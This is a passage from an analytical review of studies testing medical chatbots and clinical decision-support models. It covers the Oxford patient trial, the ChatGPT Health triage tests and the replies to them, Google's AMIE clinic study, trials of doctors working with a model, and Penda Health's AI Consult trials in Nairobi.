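The models were about 18 months out of date when the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had retired the model used in the study, that its current models answer health questions significantly better, and that ChatGPT had become about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions could bring out symptoms that users leave out. They would help less with people who saw the right condition on the screen but didn't choose it, unless the model also became clearer about which suggestion to take seriously. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

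Asking the right questions is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account and a properly formulated case, which doctors close by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66. Language models seem to be worse than doctors at questioning patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), doctors in specialist training and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with a limit of 20 turns. The doctors diagnosed 48% correctly and averaged about seven turns, while the models diagnosed 27% correctly and averaged about twelve. The Oxford results give reason to distrust simulated patients as stand-ins for the public,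 but this comparison is fairer because the doctors and models questioned the same one.

The participants were also only playing patients, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star that people may use a chatbot differently when the illness is their own. This could bias the results in either direction. A real patient is more motivated than a volunteer who earns £2.25 for the study, and can answer questions that the case doesn't cover. But the volunteers had every relevant symptom written out for them, while a real patient may not notice a stiff neck. The cases also covered only common conditions, some of which participants may have recognized without help.

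### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the problem, which produced 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health answered each prompt with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

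For half of the cases, the three doctors who set the answers considered only one letter acceptable:

| Right answer | Responses that were correct | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, monitor at home | 35.2% | too urgent |
| B, doctor within weeks | 93.0% | |
| C, doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% | |
| D, emergency department now | 48.4% | not urgent enough |

News reports concentrated on the last row. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That is 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 covered only two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five came from 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. All five were for the version with lab results, which apparently led ChatGPT Health to rate the case as less urgent. In a separate test of four textbook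 emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such errors in 128 responses. The 51.6% therefore applies to two difficult scenarios and isn't a general rate of missed emergencies.

Among the cases with two acceptable letters, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of responses that shifted to another letter from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the shifted answers remained acceptable. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal lab results. This result doesn't depend on how a doctor would grade the urgency of the case.

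### The replies to the triage test

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use the product. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026), the company designed the product for conversations in which people add context through follow-up questions. The test required the chatbot to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask for more information.

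Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by running the 60 original cases, without the variations, on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording of the cases and the form of the answers but kept the medical facts the same. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters.

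| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with exam-style instructions | letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without those instructions | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy barely changed, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. Every free-text error was an answer the judges scored as C. For the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. When asked to choose a letter after the same message, the models chose D every time.

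Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate comes from the format. This only partly supports OpenAI's objection, because letting the models answer in their own words made the measured result worse. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say this doesn't hold in general. Their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini. The original cases without variations include only four emergency answers from it, one of them wrong.

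Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients, but the one doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

Sixty percent of the free-text answers contained conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a reading is high. Such advice may be medically sound, but it leaves the patient with more to do, and the Oxford participants often failed to act on much simpler correct suggestions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests that allow questions from the model and supply prewritten answers. These tests would show whether the questions cover the right things, but finding out whether people follow the advice would still require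 real users.

Other tests of chatbots with written cases give a wide range of results:

- *Respiratory questions.* *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4.7% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. For high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.
- *Depression in older people.* *Large language models for late-life depression* found rates of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.
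- *General care-seeking advice.* In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors recommended too much urgency. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognized both emergencies every time but recommended self-care in only 13.4% of the responses where it was enough.

The last study had only two emergency cases, so its perfect score is weak evidence of performance on unusual emergencies. Its errors on mild cases match those of ChatGPT Health, which advised 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. None of these tests involved human users, so they can't show whether patients now get more help from the models than the Oxford participants did.

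Doctors draw different practical conclusions from the two *Nature Medicine* studies. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. In Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School also advises against using them to triage emergencies, but recommends them for preparing for a doctor's appointment or understanding it afterwards. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco encourages patients to use them, because care is hard to afford and reach and the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The Oxford trial can't test that claim because it had no group that went without help. In the trial, people who used an ordinary web search did as well as or better than those who used the chatbots of 2024.

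## Diagnostic models tried with doctors and patients in clinics

In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study in which 98 patients described their illness to Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), before seeing a doctor. They came from a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital that had treated the emergency patients in the o1 study. AMIE asked them questions, so they had more help than the Oxford volunteers in working out which symptoms mattered. A doctor watched every conversation live.

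### 98 patients who talked to AMIE

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) gives the details in a long version from March. Peter Brodeur also led the o1 study. AMIE is a harness around Google's general model Gemini 2.5, which had no further medical training. The harness keeps a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft treatment plan, and updates them as the patient answers. AMIE first asks about the main complaint, then chooses questions based on the diagnoses it is considering. It repeats its understanding back to the patient, who can correct it, and only then presents possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the doctor.

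The patients typed to AMIE from home up to five days before an urgent appointment. The supervising doctor followed on a shared screen and had to stop the conversation if anyone was at risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if the advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different doctor saw the patient at the appointment and received the transcript and a summary.

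Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 of those also went to their appointment. The supervisors did not stop any of the conversations. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, supervisors would have stopped more than 40 conversations if all 1,452 of the clinic's urgent visits in the study period had begun with AMIE.

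No conversation with AMIE was stopped for safety, but some had problems. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the *Lancet* version reports one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. A doctor later rated another conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. The March version mentions only three remarks by supervisors, one of which corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come.

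The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE can recognize an emergency, a task ChatGPT Health had trouble with. The study also excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

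### The final diagnosis and the comparison with doctors

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then graded AMIE's lists on the Bond scale. AMIE's first suggestion was the final diagnosis, or very close to it, for 55 of the 98 patients (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% of patients and among its first seven for 90%.

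For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. The clinic doctors were supposed to receive AMIE's list before the visit, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to grade it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Illnesses that pass without tests may also be easier to diagnose.

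AMIE's confidence did not help distinguish right lists of diagnoses from wrong ones. Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities AMIE assigned to each diagnosis after every turn, and its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not the final list was right.

Eight other internal medicine specialists rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the clinic doctors, without being told who had written which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) and safe (p = 1.0) the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE kept more possibilities open, and so planned a less efficient workup, because it could not examine the patient or read the medical record.

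Many of the doctors had read AMIE's transcript, so this comparison does not show how AMIE would do against doctors working without it. If AMIE gave a doctor a good idea, the doctor's score went up too. The raters were also not fully blind to the source. They guessed the author in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AMIE and the doctors were equally good.

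### What the Boston study can support without a control group

Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so their visits can't be compared with similar visits that began without it. Doctors returned 60 questionnaires, and in 16 of them they said they'd had no chance to read the transcript beforehand. In the other 44, doctors found the transcript helpful for preparing in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study can't show whether those changes made care better or worse.

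The claim in the title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), rests mainly on interviews. Ten doctors and 20 patients described better-prepared visits, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching their conversations with AMIE. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that Google's parent company paid for the study.

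The study is better evidence on a more basic question, whether ordinary patients can give a chatbot a useful history before a visit. Most could, but seven of the 114 patients dropped out because of technical trouble or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were too slow, so the results come from both models.

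Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor supervising each conversation. The researchers agree that the study does not support autonomous use. Their safety result applies to AMIE supervised by a doctor who watched for errors and corrected them minutes later. This supervision is expensive, and a clinic would probably want to drop it in routine use.

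### Three trials of doctors with a model

The doctors in Boston received whatever AMIE produced. Other researchers have randomly assigned doctors to different ways of working with a model, using written cases:

- Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors ordinary access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 in late 2023.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a customized GPT-4 on 70 doctors and varied whether the doctor or the model answered first.
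- MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial called ALLIANCE, in which 82 doctors in Germany and Norway worked with or without Prof. Valmed, a medical language model cleared for sale in the EU.

| System | Measure | Doctors without a model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Customized GPT-4, model answers first | average score | 75% | 85% | 87% |
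| Customized GPT-4, doctor answers first | average score | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Prof. Valmed | first diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the 2023 trial, doctors had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases, on which o1-preview was later tested. Doctors with ChatGPT scored two points higher than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from four points lower to eight points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without ChatGPT, so even if the true gain from using it were eight points, that would be half of GPT-4's lead.

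The scoring favored the model somewhat. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each one, which a doctor short of time may not write out in full. Only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own, and five of the 25 doctors with ChatGPT had never used a language model. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

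Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but designed the system to compare the doctor's answers with the model's. In one group, the doctor saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before answering. In the other, the doctor answered first with ordinary reference tools, then gave the model both the case and the answer. The system then showed the two answers side by side, marked where they disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the case with it before submitting a final answer.

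Both groups scored well above the 75% of doctors without a model. The difference between them was only three points and not statistically significant, but on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone, apparently because it puts the model's median beside the doctors' averages.)

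Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2023 trial to the redesigned collaboration. This is plausible but not established, because their trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. The trials took place a year apart, and the doctors in the later one had more experience with language models. The 75% baseline is also what the second group scored on its first answers, so part of that group's seven-point gain could come from looking at a case twice, which might help a doctor even without a model.

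### Prof. Valmed and the time it saved

The ALLIANCE trial gave each doctor three rare-disease cases from published reports. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Doctors given Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others, who could use any resource except language models, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration.

The accuracy figures are consistent with 42 doctors using Prof. Valmed and 40 working without it. If those numbers are right, each group named the right disease first 42 times, out of 126 cases with the tool and 120 without it. When any of three suggested diagnoses counted, the doctors with Prof. Valmed were right in 49.2% of cases and the others in 39.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

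The tool was still better than no help. Doctors in that group were right 22% of the time before opening Prof. Valmed, and their accuracy rose by about 11 points after they used it. Doctors who looked things up in the usual way did equally well but took more than twice as long. Saving time is a benefit, but two thirds of the quick first diagnoses were wrong, and doctors who get a wrong answer sooner may also stop looking sooner.

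### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work during real visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool intervenes.

When the officer moves on from a section of the electronic record, such as the notes, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each type of response. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow triggers a bell alert that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep the original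 decision. In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Much of the design work went into deciding when to check the record and when to raise an alert. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to use the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy was too late, because the officer had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to change it. Early versions also raised red alerts for missing details that officers at Penda don't usually record, so Penda relaxed that rule to keep officers from starting to ignore the alerts.

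Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. The paper lists 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The errors per 100 visits in the table are rough estimates from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

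| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Errors per 100 visits without it | Errors per 100 visits with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 32% | 28 | 19 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 36 | 32 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35 | 29 |
| Treatment | 13% | 55 | 48 |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which is a lot for software that adds little work. But the raters saw only the records, which will look better if a tool prompts officers to write down more, even when patients get the same care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Follow-up calls reached about 39% of patients. Among those reached, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

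*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that relies less on written records. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Doctors at the clinics treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones had been assisted. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

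### A larger trial of patient outcomes

A second trial of AI Consult, from April to July 2025, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

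After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, although patients were spread very unevenly. One clinic treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another treated 90 with it and 585 without. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics, which the adjustment is meant to remove. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

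Experts again rated the records as better. With the tool, the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The claim in the title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore holds for what officers wrote down, but less clearly for what they prescribed.

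Several things may explain why better records did not clearly improve health. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, so it had few failures to prevent. Most patients had a fever or an infection, and many of those illnesses get better even when they are treated incorrectly. The benefit of treating high blood pressure would take much longer than 14 days to appear. The trial also began only four days after the first study ended. Any officers who had used the tool in the first study and then joined the control group may have kept some of the habits they learned, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

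An average can also hide rare cases in which the tool matters a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and a trial of this size could easily miss a large but rare benefit.

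### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

A doctor who checks a model's advice can make two mistakes: rejecting it when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. Suppose that a doctor alone is right in 75 of 100 cases, that a model is right in 90, and that their errors are independent. On average, the model is then right in 22.5 of the 25 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong in 7.5 of the 75 the doctor gets right. If the doctor accepts a share *a* of the model's answers in those 22.5 cases and a share *b* in those 7.5, the doctor ends up right in 75 + 22.5*a* − 7.5*b* cases.

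| How the doctor responds when the model disagrees | Right answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the model | 75 |
| Accepts 20% of good corrections and no bad ones | 79.5 |
| Accepts half of both kinds | 82.5 |
| Accepts everything | 90 |
| Accepts 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones | 91.5 |

To do better than the model alone, a doctor has to tell the model's good corrections from its bad ones. A cautious doctor who takes little advice makes few new errors but misses most of the benefit. In the three trials with written cases, doctors with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

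The Nairobi trial has the best measurement of ignored advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all the other 82 alerts, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice.

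Officers may have had practical reasons that the experts couldn't see in the record. In the first study, some officers wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late to help.

Accepting bad advice is harder to measure, because researchers need to know what the doctor would have answered without it. Everett and colleagues knew this for the doctors who answered before seeing the model's opinion. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. In 11 of those 12 cases, the score fell by only one point out of four.

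The ALLIANCE researchers found that over-reliance on Prof. Valmed was substantial and under-reliance uncommon. This fits the accuracy figures, since doctors using the tool were right 33.3% of the time, exactly the tool's own rate. With the tool, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two grew from 17 points to 24.

Having the doctor answer first should protect the doctor's independent judgment, but the doctor's answer can then influence the model's. Everett and colleagues told the model to disregard the doctor's answer when forming its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it had not. A model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is of little use for catching errors, so it would be safer to keep the doctor's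 answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

Pushing clinicians to act on alerts can also lead them to follow bad ones. In the first Nairobi study, officers initially left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached the officers and told each one how they ranked against their peers on this measure, and the rate fell substantially. But the measure also counts it as a failure when an officer rightly overrules a bad alert. The experts in the later trial judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, so pressure to clear every alert would carry some risk.

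The opposite remedy is to make doctors more skeptical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of prompts meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In a clinic like Penda's, where officers already disregard much sound advice, such prompts could do more harm than good unless they also help officers recognize correct advice.
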